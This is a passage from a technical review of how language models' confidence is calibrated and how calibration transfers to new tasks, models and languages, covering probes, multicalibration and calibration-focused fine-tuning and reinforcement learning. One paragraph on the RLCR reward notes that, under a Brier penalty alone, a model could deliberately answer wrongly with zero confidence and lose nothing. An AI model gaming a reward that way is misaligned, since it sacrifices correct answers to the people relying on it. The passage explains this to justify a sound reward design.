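On MMLU, a single borrowed temperature achieved 71 per cent of the reduction possible with the subject's own labels, and Thermometer achieved 92 per cent. MMLU's subjects share a format, so transfer between them is relatively easy. On 23 tasks from the more varied BIG-bench, Thermometer was no better than the borrowed temperature for this model, within the margin of error. For an older model, FLAN-T5-XL, it did better on 20 of the 23 tasks. Thermometer also needs varied training tasks, and it improved sharply when their number rose from five to ten. When a new MMLU subject had fewer than about 30 labels, Thermometer beat a temperature fitted on those labels.

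Adaptive temperature scaling sets a separate temperature for each token. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added one layer to a chat model to predict these temperatures from its activations, and trained it on Alpaca GPT-4. Training raised the probability of the model's top token when that token was right and spread probability more evenly when it was wrong. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the method reduced ECE from 0.298 to 0.125 on MMLU, where a single temperature fitted to the same data only reduced it to 0.270, and from 0.221 to 0.069 on TriviaQA. For a Qwen chat model, it reduced ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.272 to 0.254.

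The benchmarks weren't entirely new to the method, because Xie and colleagues compared settings on MMLU and noticed that stronger smoothing hurt TriviaQA. The method's advantage over a single temperature may also depend on the confidence measure, since Lamb and colleagues found that a single temperature worked better for semantic confidence.

A more recent paper, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), uses the solved examples that people often put in a prompt to check the language model's predictions. As the model processes the examples in order, it assigns a probability to each possible label before reaching the correct one. The paper's network, CalibFormer, takes these probabilities and a record of which predictions were right, and estimates the chance that the next prediction is right. CalibFormer doesn't receive the text itself,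 so it isn't tied to a particular subject or language model.

Twenty examples are too few to fit a reliable map. If the model gets 12 right, its accuracy has a standard error of 0.11. CalibFormer compensates by learning from other tasks how early successes and failures relate to later ones. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three models and ten classification tasks, and ignored its predictions for the first five examples so that it couldn't just memorise typical accuracies. They also altered some confidences and labels to expose it to more kinds of miscalibration.

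CalibFormer cut average ECE by 41 to 73 per cent for four models it had not been trained on, across eight new tasks such as detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.045 with randomly chosen examples. The method also consistently beat a temperature fitted on the prompt's own examples. This is the best result so far for one correction across both new tasks and new models, but it applies only to classification with a fixed list of labels and requires some correct answers from the new task. CalibFormer transfers a way of using those few answers rather than a fixed mapping from raw to corrected confidence.

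### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration requires confidences to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, not only on average. In each group, answers with a confidence of 0.7 must be right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. The groups, such as law questions, long questions and questions with numerical answers, may overlap.

In the earlier example, the model's answers at a confidence of 0.7 are right 60 per cent of the time in trivia and 80 per cent in mathematics, with equal numbers of both. An ordinary map leaves the confidence at 0.7, because the overall accuracy is also 0.7. A multicalibration procedure finds a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ, shifts those confidences by the size of the gap, and repeats until no sizeable gap remains. Here it would lower the trivia confidences to 0.6 and raise the mathematics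 confidences to 0.8. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it affects times the square of the gap, here 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Because the score can't fall below zero, the procedure must eventually stop.

Calibration within each task helps transfer because it carries over to any mixture of those tasks. If answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time in trivia and in mathematics separately, they are also right 70 per cent of the time in any mixture of the two. A new benchmark with nine trivia questions for every mathematics question would need no new map, provided its questions resemble those used for fitting. An ordinary map fitted on equal numbers of trivia and mathematics questions would leave the confidence at 0.7 when accuracy on the new mixture is 62 per cent.

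The choice of groups therefore determines which new tasks the method can handle. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with groups that matter for the application and adds others, aiming to lower squared error as well. Longer lists cover more mixtures but leave fewer graded answers in each group, so more of the gaps between confidence and accuracy are due to chance. A legal benchmark from a country whose laws are missing from the fitting data isn't a mixture of the listed groups, so multicalibration provides no guarantee for it.

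## Predicting correctness on new tasks from hidden states and past results

Most recalibration maps use only the raw confidence. A correctness predictor uses more information, such as the model's activations or the full text of the question and answer. This could help on a new task, because the predictor can give different predictions for two questions with the same raw confidence. It could also hurt, because some of the extra information may relate to correctness only in the data used for fitting.

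### How to build and test a predictor

Researchers usually proceed in five steps:

1. Ask the model questions from one dataset and sample one or more answers to each.
2. Grade the answers.
3. Record the input for the predictor, which may be activations or text.
4. Fit a classifier that converts this input into a probability of being right.
5. Apply the classifier unchanged to another dataset, and compare it with one fitted there.

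An input taken before the model answers takes almost no compute to obtain, but it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence. Taking the input afterwards allows the confidence to depend on the particular answer.

The most common classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability with the same function as logistic scaling, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−sum).

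A linear probe can keep its ranking on a new task but lose its calibration. Suppose that on the training task the probe's sum is 1.4 for easy questions and −1.4 for hard ones. These sums give confidences of 0.80 and 0.20, which match the model's accuracy. On a new task, the activations differ slightly for every question because the text looks different, and this lowers every sum by 2. The confidences become 0.35 and 0.03. If the model still gets 80 per cent of the easy questions and 20 per cent of the hard ones right, AUROC doesn't change, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.31, assuming equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

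### The "I know" predictor of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues ran the first detailed test of this kind. They added an output to their 52-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned the whole model so that this output would predict the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. For each TriviaQA question they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". This trains the output to predict the model's success rate on each question, the target that Yang and colleagues later named capability calibration.

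The researchers then tried the predictor on four other kinds of task: arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word at the end of a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K. They also trained a second version on TriviaQA and all of these except GSM8K, called "broad" in the table:

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, broad | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
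| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic shows most clearly that ranking can transfer without calibration. A predictor trained only on trivia separated the sums the model could do from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, better than on trivia itself. But its Brier score was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. If the scores of right and wrong cases follow bell curves of equal width, a calibrated predictor with the same AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.11 at most. Including arithmetic in the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. Some of that improvement came from better ranking, but by the 0.11 estimate, more than half came from removing the calibration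 error.

The trivia-trained predictor was generally underconfident on the new tasks. On LAMBADA it did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 would have, because it gave low confidence to almost every passage. Its AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python tended to rise with model size.

Most of the results after broader training aren't evidence of transfer, since the training data then included arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Only GSM8K was still new, and on it the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration improved, but the direction of the error changed. The trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while the one with broader training was overconfident. A correction that raised the first predictor's confidences would therefore have made the second's calibration worse. As the paper warns, the Brier scores for GSM8K are not very informative, because the model failed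 most of the problems and a predictor can score well by giving all of them low confidence.

The predictor did respond sensibly to some changes not included in its training. Its confidence on the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 rose from 18 to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before it. On GSM8K, confidence generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution. Wrong solutions also raised it, but less than correct ones, and solutions to a different problem lowered it.

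### Ranking questions with a simpler probe

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a much simpler predictor on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each TriviaQA question, before the model answered, and averaged them separately for the questions the model then got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. About 2,560 questions were enough to match the results from the full training set of some 48,000.

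They compared this probe with a classifier that had only a numerical summary of the question's text, from a separate OpenAI embedding model, and with the models' stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models:

| Test set | Probe from TriviaQA | Text classifier from TriviaQA | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
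| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia but lost most of its value on other tasks, and on simple arithmetic it ranked questions worse than chance. It had presumably learned which trivia topics the model was bad at, which wouldn't help with arithmetic. The probe still worked well on other factual questions and on simple arithmetic. It wasn't always the best method, though the paper's summary suggests it was for everything but GSM8K. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, stated confidence reached 0.91 and the probe 0.84, and for Qwen 2.5 7B on medals the text classifier did better than the probe.

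All three methods failed on GSM8K. A probe fitted on GSM8K itself worked reasonably well there, so the activations do contain some information about success on the task, but it lies in a different direction. The models got only 11 to 44 per cent of the problems right, which suggests they answered without much written working. The result may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

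The scores in this study aren't probabilities, so the study provides no evidence about calibration. The direction still seems to track something like confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score, and for one Mistral model, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein.

### Moving probes between benchmarks

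Yang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities transfer. They fitted a linear probe to each of seven datasets for each of their three models, with the question's activations averaged over all layers as the input, and tested every probe on all seven. The table gives the capability loss, the mean squared difference between confidence and success rate, for some of the combinations:

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
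|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 0.334 | 0.426 | 0.569 |
| SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K | SimpleQA Verified | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.138 | 0.241 | 0.027 |
| SimpleQA | GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.437 | 0.853 |

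The worst cases are about as bad as ignoring the new questions entirely. gpt-oss-20b has an accuracy of 0.958 on GSM8K and 0.039 on SimpleQA Verified. Always stating 0.958 on SimpleQA Verified would give a loss of at least (0.958 − 0.039)², or 0.84. The probe trained on GSM8K had a similar loss there, 0.863. In the opposite direction, the probe trained on SimpleQA Verified had a loss of 0.853 on GSM8K. Both probes seem to have carried over little more than the model's accuracy on the data they were trained on.

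Even between two sets of factual questions, transfer worked in only one direction. A probe trained on TriviaQA did fairly well on SimpleQA Verified, but one trained on SimpleQA did terribly on TriviaQA. This is probably because the models get roughly half to two thirds of TriviaQA right, so the training data include plenty of successes and failures. SimpleQA provides hardly any successes to learn from, and a probe can do well on it just by giving low confidence to every answer.

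Transfer from trivia to mathematics depended on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, the TriviaQA probe was slightly better on GSM8K than the probe fitted on GSM8K, but for Qwen3-8B it had six times the loss of the GSM8K probe. The losses on TriviaQA did not predict this difference, since they were nearly the same for all three models.

Mixing the training data helped only in some cases. A probe fitted on TriviaQA and GSM8K together did well on both and was also good on SimpleQA Verified. On MATH-500, however, it was worse than the probe fitted on GSM8K alone for all three models, and for Qwen3-8B its loss was twice as high (0.138 against 0.068). These results don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that the mixed probe generalises to related tasks such as competition mathematics. On MMLU and GPQA, the mixed probe beat the probes fitted on those benchmarks for gpt-oss-20b, but did worse than either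 single-dataset probe for Qwen3-8B.

An experiment in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) suggests that these failures do not come entirely from differences in accuracy. If they did, the odds correction for a new accuracy would go a long way towards fixing them. Probes that use activations recorded after the answer are usually better than those that use only the question, but they require the model to write the answer first. Kale's method fits a probe on the later activations, then trains a second predictor to reproduce the probe's confidences from the question's activations alone.

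The new method worked within a domain. With 500 training examples from other benchmarks of the same kind, such as other sets of factual questions, its average ECE over five open models was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary question-only probe. It failed across domains, for example from factual recall to mathematics. Its ECE there was between 0.56 and 0.63, depending on the number of training examples, and the ordinary probe's was between 0.55 and 0.62. The new method was better at three of the seven training sizes and worse at four. More data didn't help either. The ordinary probe's ECE was 0.57 with 25 examples and 0.60 with 500.

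Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 per cent. A predictor that always stated 0.5 would then have an ECE of at most 0.15. If the balancing also applied to the cross-domain test, unequal accuracy can't explain an ECE of 0.6, and the predictors must have often been wrong when they gave confidences close to 0 or 1. This would happen if the activations for a new domain were far from those in the training data, as in the shifted-sums example but on a larger scale.

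### Transfer between languages

Translation offers a cleaner test, because the questions stay the same and only the language changes. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, fitted linear probes on French questions and answers and tested them on five other languages. They used two models with 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, MKQA and an open-ended version of Global-MMLU, which is MMLU in many languages. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on Global-MMLU, with activations recorded after the answer:

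| Language | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Ranking transferred better than calibration, as it did with arithmetic in 2022. AUROC fell by at most 0.06, while ECE more than doubled for Russian. Probes fitted on Russian or Japanese itself had an ECE of about 0.15, so the error above that level came from the transfer.

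From the results for all pairs of languages, Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that a probe's ranking gets worse as the languages become less closely related, which changes the activations. They conclude that its calibration depends instead on the difference in the model's accuracy between the two languages. The results for the French probes fit this second conclusion only loosely. Their ECE differs by 0.11 between Russian and Japanese, although the model is equally accurate in both. On MKQA, ECE rose from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish, even though accuracy is 0.18 in both.

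A change of language is usually a milder test than a change of task. In the table, accuracy in the other languages is within 0.13 of accuracy in French, while accuracy on GSM8K and SimpleQA Verified differs by about 0.9. But a distant language can worsen ranking just as much. For probes that use only the question, AUROC on Japanese MKQA was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for a probe fitted on Japanese. The 0.57 is close to the trivia probes' average of 0.56 on GSM8K, even though the Japanese questions are translations of the French ones.

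Calibration transferred better for question-only probes than for probes that used the answer. On Global-MMLU in Russian, a new language for the probes, ECE was 0.21 for the question-only probe and 0.42 for the probe that used the answer, for instance, even though the latter gave the better ranking.

### Learning from the results of many models

The predictors so far learn from one model's results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single predictor on the graded answers of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their predictor, the language model Qwen3-8B, reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The probability it assigns to "yes" serves as the confidence that the answer is right. It doesn't need access to the other models' activations, so it also works for commercial models.

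They compared the general predictor with specialists, versions of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on the results of only one model. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the general predictor on as many examples and for as many steps as all eight specialists combined. On MMLU answers by Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.857 for the specialist and 0.890 for the general predictor. On MMLU answers by Gemma 3 27B, it was 0.811 for the specialist and 0.865 for the general predictor. ECE was below 0.04 in all four cases.

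The next table shows how the general predictor, trained on MMLU answers, did outside its training data. The specialists had been trained on the same model and dataset as the test, and AUROC again comes before ECE:

| What is new | Test answers | Specialist | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Phi-3-mini on MMLU | 0.853, 0.026 | 0.876, 0.017 |
| The model | Qwen3-32B on MMLU | 0.876, 0.022 | 0.877, 0.029 |
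| The dataset | Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | 0.895, 0.023 | 0.896, 0.105 |

Ranking and calibration both transferred to new models, but only ranking transferred to a new dataset. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a recalibration map on 5 per cent of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, and ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.031. This is useful for anyone who can grade a few hundred answers from the new task. However, the result covers transfer in only one direction between two datasets that both test mostly knowledge, so it doesn't show that 700 answers would be enough for a move from trivia to mathematics.

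The researchers also removed parts of the predictor's input to see what it used. Accuracy fell when they cut the answer's wording and kept only the chosen option, and fell again when they removed the option. So the predictor used the way an answer was phrased, its own estimate of whether the answer was true, and the kind of question. Removing the name of the model from the version that used only the chosen option lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

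### Does a model have an advantage in judging itself?

Xiao and colleagues argue from these results that predicting correctness is a general skill that doesn't require introspection, meaning a model's special access to its own knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' success, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. When they had only the questions, the two did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success correctly 69.35 per cent of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 69.0 per cent of the time.

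This second comparison is less decisive than it looks. Always predicting success would be right about 66 per cent of the time, because that is the share of MMLU questions Llama answers correctly. Neither predictor did much better than that, so an advantage from self-knowledge would be hard to detect.

Kadavath and colleagues looked for such an advantage in 2022 and found a small one. They pretrained two models with 12 billion parameters, A and B, on different data, and trained each to predict its own success on TriviaQA. A's average confidence was 0.463 on questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on questions that only B could answer. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The predictors therefore learned something specific to each model, but not necessarily by introspection. Each was trained on its own model's graded answers, and could have learned from them which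 topics that model was strong or weak on.

The second experiment separates the two explanations by keeping the grades fixed and changing the model that learns from them. For predicting A's success, starting from A gave an AUROC of 0.8633 and starting from B gave 0.8631. For predicting B's success, starting from B gave 0.8717 and starting from A gave 0.8460. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any advantage one model has in general and leaves an advantage of 0.013 for self-prediction. This difference is small, comes almost entirely from predicting B's success, and has no margin of error attached.

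The two studies are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. An advantage of 0.013 is easy to miss in a test like that of Xiao and colleagues. It is also smaller than the gains of 0.033 and 0.054 that they got on Llama and Gemma by training on eight models' results instead of one. A broad record of graded answers thus seems to be more useful than having the same model answer the questions and judge the answers. This fits the earlier evidence that models' estimates of which questions are hard largely agree. The 2026 conference abstract of *Generalized Correctness Models* is also more cautious than the preprint. It omits the statement that language models have little self-knowledge for this purpose, but keeps the finding that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. It also adds results on Spider, a set of database queries.

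Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret their results the other way, as evidence that a model's activations contain a signal of its own competence that isn't in the question's text. Their probe did transfer much better than the text classifier. But the classifier's input came from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparing meanings and may represent difficulty poorly. Any large language model's activations might have worked as well as the model's own. The study didn't test this by fitting a second probe to the same grades using an unrelated language model's activations.

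## Training models to state calibrated confidence on tasks they have not seen

Recalibration maps and correctness predictors assign a new confidence score to an answer, but the model still writes "95 per cent sure" in its reply. Further training can change what it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies that state a suitable confidence. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the confidence it generates fits the outcome. Either kind of training can also change the answers, so studies need to report accuracy as well as calibration.

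### Confidence targets from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every example. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, made targets for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and take the share of the most common answer.
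2. Group questions with the same share, and measure how often the most common answer is right in each group.
3. Use that accuracy as the target, plus random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction so that the model doesn't just memorise a few values.
4. Train the model to write the most common answer, followed by the target.

On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the model might be right on only 35% of the questions where eight of its ten sampled answers match. The target confidence for those questions is then about 0.35, not 0.8. In effect, the procedure fits a recalibration map on sample agreement and teaches the model to state the result after a single answer. The answers in the training examples are the model's own, right or wrong, and training hardly changed its accuracy.

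CalibSFT, the method from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, samples 50 answers per question and trains the model to state a target confidence after each one. It trains the model to imitate the reasoning only where the answer is right. Each target is halfway between the success rate on the question and the answer's own outcome, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. These targets average 0.6, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best to state 0.6. The targets would be too cautious for a model that could tell them apart perfectly, which should state 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

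### Fine-tuned models on new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, separately and together. They then tested them on TruthfulQA, on medical questions from MetaMedQA, and on legal tasks from LegalBench. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
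| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All three | TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| All three | MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| All three | LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The in-domain gains look larger than they would on ordinary questions. The researchers dropped many questions on which all ten samples agreed, from both the training and test data, to spread the targets more evenly. Models usually get such questions right, so dropping them lowers accuracy on the test. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if its accuracy is 25 per cent or lower, yet even models with 7 billion parameters get more than 90 per cent of the full GSM8K right.

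The model learned its confidence on unusually hard questions, but the TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA tests kept all their questions, including easier ones, on which the model could be too cautious. This may be why ECE rose on TruthfulQA even though AUROC improved. The paper doesn't mark that rise as statistically significant, but it does mark a smaller change on fewer questions in another comparison (from 0.33 to 0.27), so the missing mark is little reason to dismiss the rise. On LegalBench, calibration improved clearly, but the gain in AUROC wasn't significant.

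### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions. The model had to pick the question it was more likely to get right, and then answer both. For training, the researchers made 2,000 pairs from each dataset and labelled the question with the higher sample agreement as the correct choice. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini made that choice on new datasets, where guessing would give 0.50:

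| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rating single answers | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Comparing questions | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Learning to rate single answers didn't help the model compare questions, or vice versa. After the model learned to compare questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence stayed the same on LegalBench and fell slightly on the other two datasets. The researchers conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than one general sense of certainty.

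The order of the output suggests a more specific reason. In the rating task, the model writes its answer first and can base its confidence on what it has just written. In the comparison task, it has to choose before writing either answer, so having learned to judge finished answers helps little. Comparison training never shows the model a numerical confidence. The separation wasn't complete, though. Rating training raised the comparison score on MetaMedQA from 0.66 to 0.74, measured by how often the model picked the question that it then got right.

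Joint training on both tasks gave better stated confidence than rating practice alone. AUROC was 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 on MetaMedQA and 0.66 on LegalBench. ECE was 0.15 on both MetaMedQA and LegalBench, and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, where it remained above the original 0.10. Part of the gain may come from additional data, since the joint model trained on more than twice as many examples as the rating model if it used both sets in full. Joint training also raised the AUROC of Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.74 over the three new datasets, but the model's comparison score was lower than after comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69).

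### A reward for the right confidence

With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty in a method that they call RLCR:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

If the model states a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. If it states a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

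Let p be the true probability that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The expected reward is:

p − [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and positive otherwise, so q = p gives the highest expected reward. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.45 and stating 1 earns 0.40. An alternative answer with a 30 per cent chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

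The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest confidence of 0.7 would lose 0.21 on average. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. Even with the reward for correctness, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalty has an upper limit, provided that correctness has enough weight. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the version with the Brier score and adds a stated confidence in the reasoning itself.

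The proof describes the best possible behaviour on the training questions. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, and it doesn't cover other tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies one obstacle: the model learns only from confidences it states. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 per cent of their answers.

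Suppose the true probability is 0.5, and a model states 0.95 in 99 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the remaining 1 per cent. The strength of the push towards 0.5 is:

share of 0.5 × share of 0.95 × difference in expected reward

If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be 25 times as strong. CalibSFT therefore comes before reinforcement learning and gives the model a wider range of confidences to try.

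### Results on new tasks

The next table compares these methods with models trained only for correct answers. It also includes CoCal, from Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, which leaves the model's statements alone and trains a probe instead. Big-Math and DeepScaleR are collections of mathematics problems, and none of the test sets was part of the training data. Each cell gives the result for the correctness-only model first:

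| Method and model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Six sets, from trivia to mathematics | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Five sets without mathematics | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Big-Math | GPQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Big-Math | GPQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
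| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | Eight general sets | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | Eight general sets | 0.52 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| CoCal, Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | Five factual sets | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.61 → 0.73 |

These rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the models and test sets differ. The CoCal figures come from two versions, one with the lowest ECE and the other with the highest AUROC.

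Damani and colleagues trained models with RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness-only training, while accuracy was almost the same. On six other datasets (TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA), RLCR's ECE was about 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA but still about half the untrained base model's 0.40. The correctness-only model had a higher ECE than the base model on these six datasets. Its ECE matched its error rate on both HotpotQA and the new datasets, and its AUROC was 0.50, as if it had stated complete confidence in every answer.

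RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a confidence. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to do the same lowered its ECE on the new datasets from 0.46 to only 0.39. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.26, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

In their Big-Math experiments, Damani and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses before RLCR. This lowered ECE on the new datasets from 0.25 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

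*CALIBER* trains models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first is the success rate over several attempts at the question, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is correct. The test results use the second confidence. Swapping the two targets for the 7B model slightly improved ECE on new Big-Math questions, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened it on SimpleQA, from 0.296 to 0.529. With only an in-domain test, the swapped version would have looked better even though it transferred worse.

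On GPQA, the 7B model became much better calibrated by lowering its confidence overall, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE fell from 0.419 before calibration training to 0.093, while its AUROC stayed at 0.58. Its Brier score after training was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always giving its accuracy, 0.382, as its confidence. The 30B model improved in both respects. Its ECE fell from 0.248 to 0.025, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Neither model was well calibrated on SimpleQA, where they got only about 5 per cent of answers right and the 30B model's ECE was still 0.399 after training.

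Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT cut its out-of-domain ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. On mathematics, the subject of the training data, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799. The lower confidence thus carried over to general questions without the improved ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Following CalibSFT with reinforcement learning (RLCR) raised out-of-domain AUROC to 0.713.

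Starting another reinforcement-learning method, C3RL, from CalibSFT instead of the original model cut its out-of-domain ECE from 0.480 to 0.174. But this didn't restore the lost discrimination. AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.630, still below that of the untrained model.

CalibSFT also made confidence follow difficulty more closely, which should weaken the hard-easy effect. Across the eight new datasets, it raised the correlation between RLCR's mean confidence and its accuracy from 0.51 to 0.73.

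**CoCal.** Ni and colleagues collected activations while Qwen3-8B learned to solve mathematics problems, and trained a four-layer network on them to predict whether each answer was right. On five sets of factual questions, ECE was 0.104 for CoCal and 0.354 for RLCR trained on the same problems. The best AUROC was 0.726 for CoCal and 0.666 for RLCR. Agreement among repeated samples needed no confidence training and had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE was 0.322 and it required ten answers per question. CoCal requires access to the activations, and it doesn't change what the model tells users.

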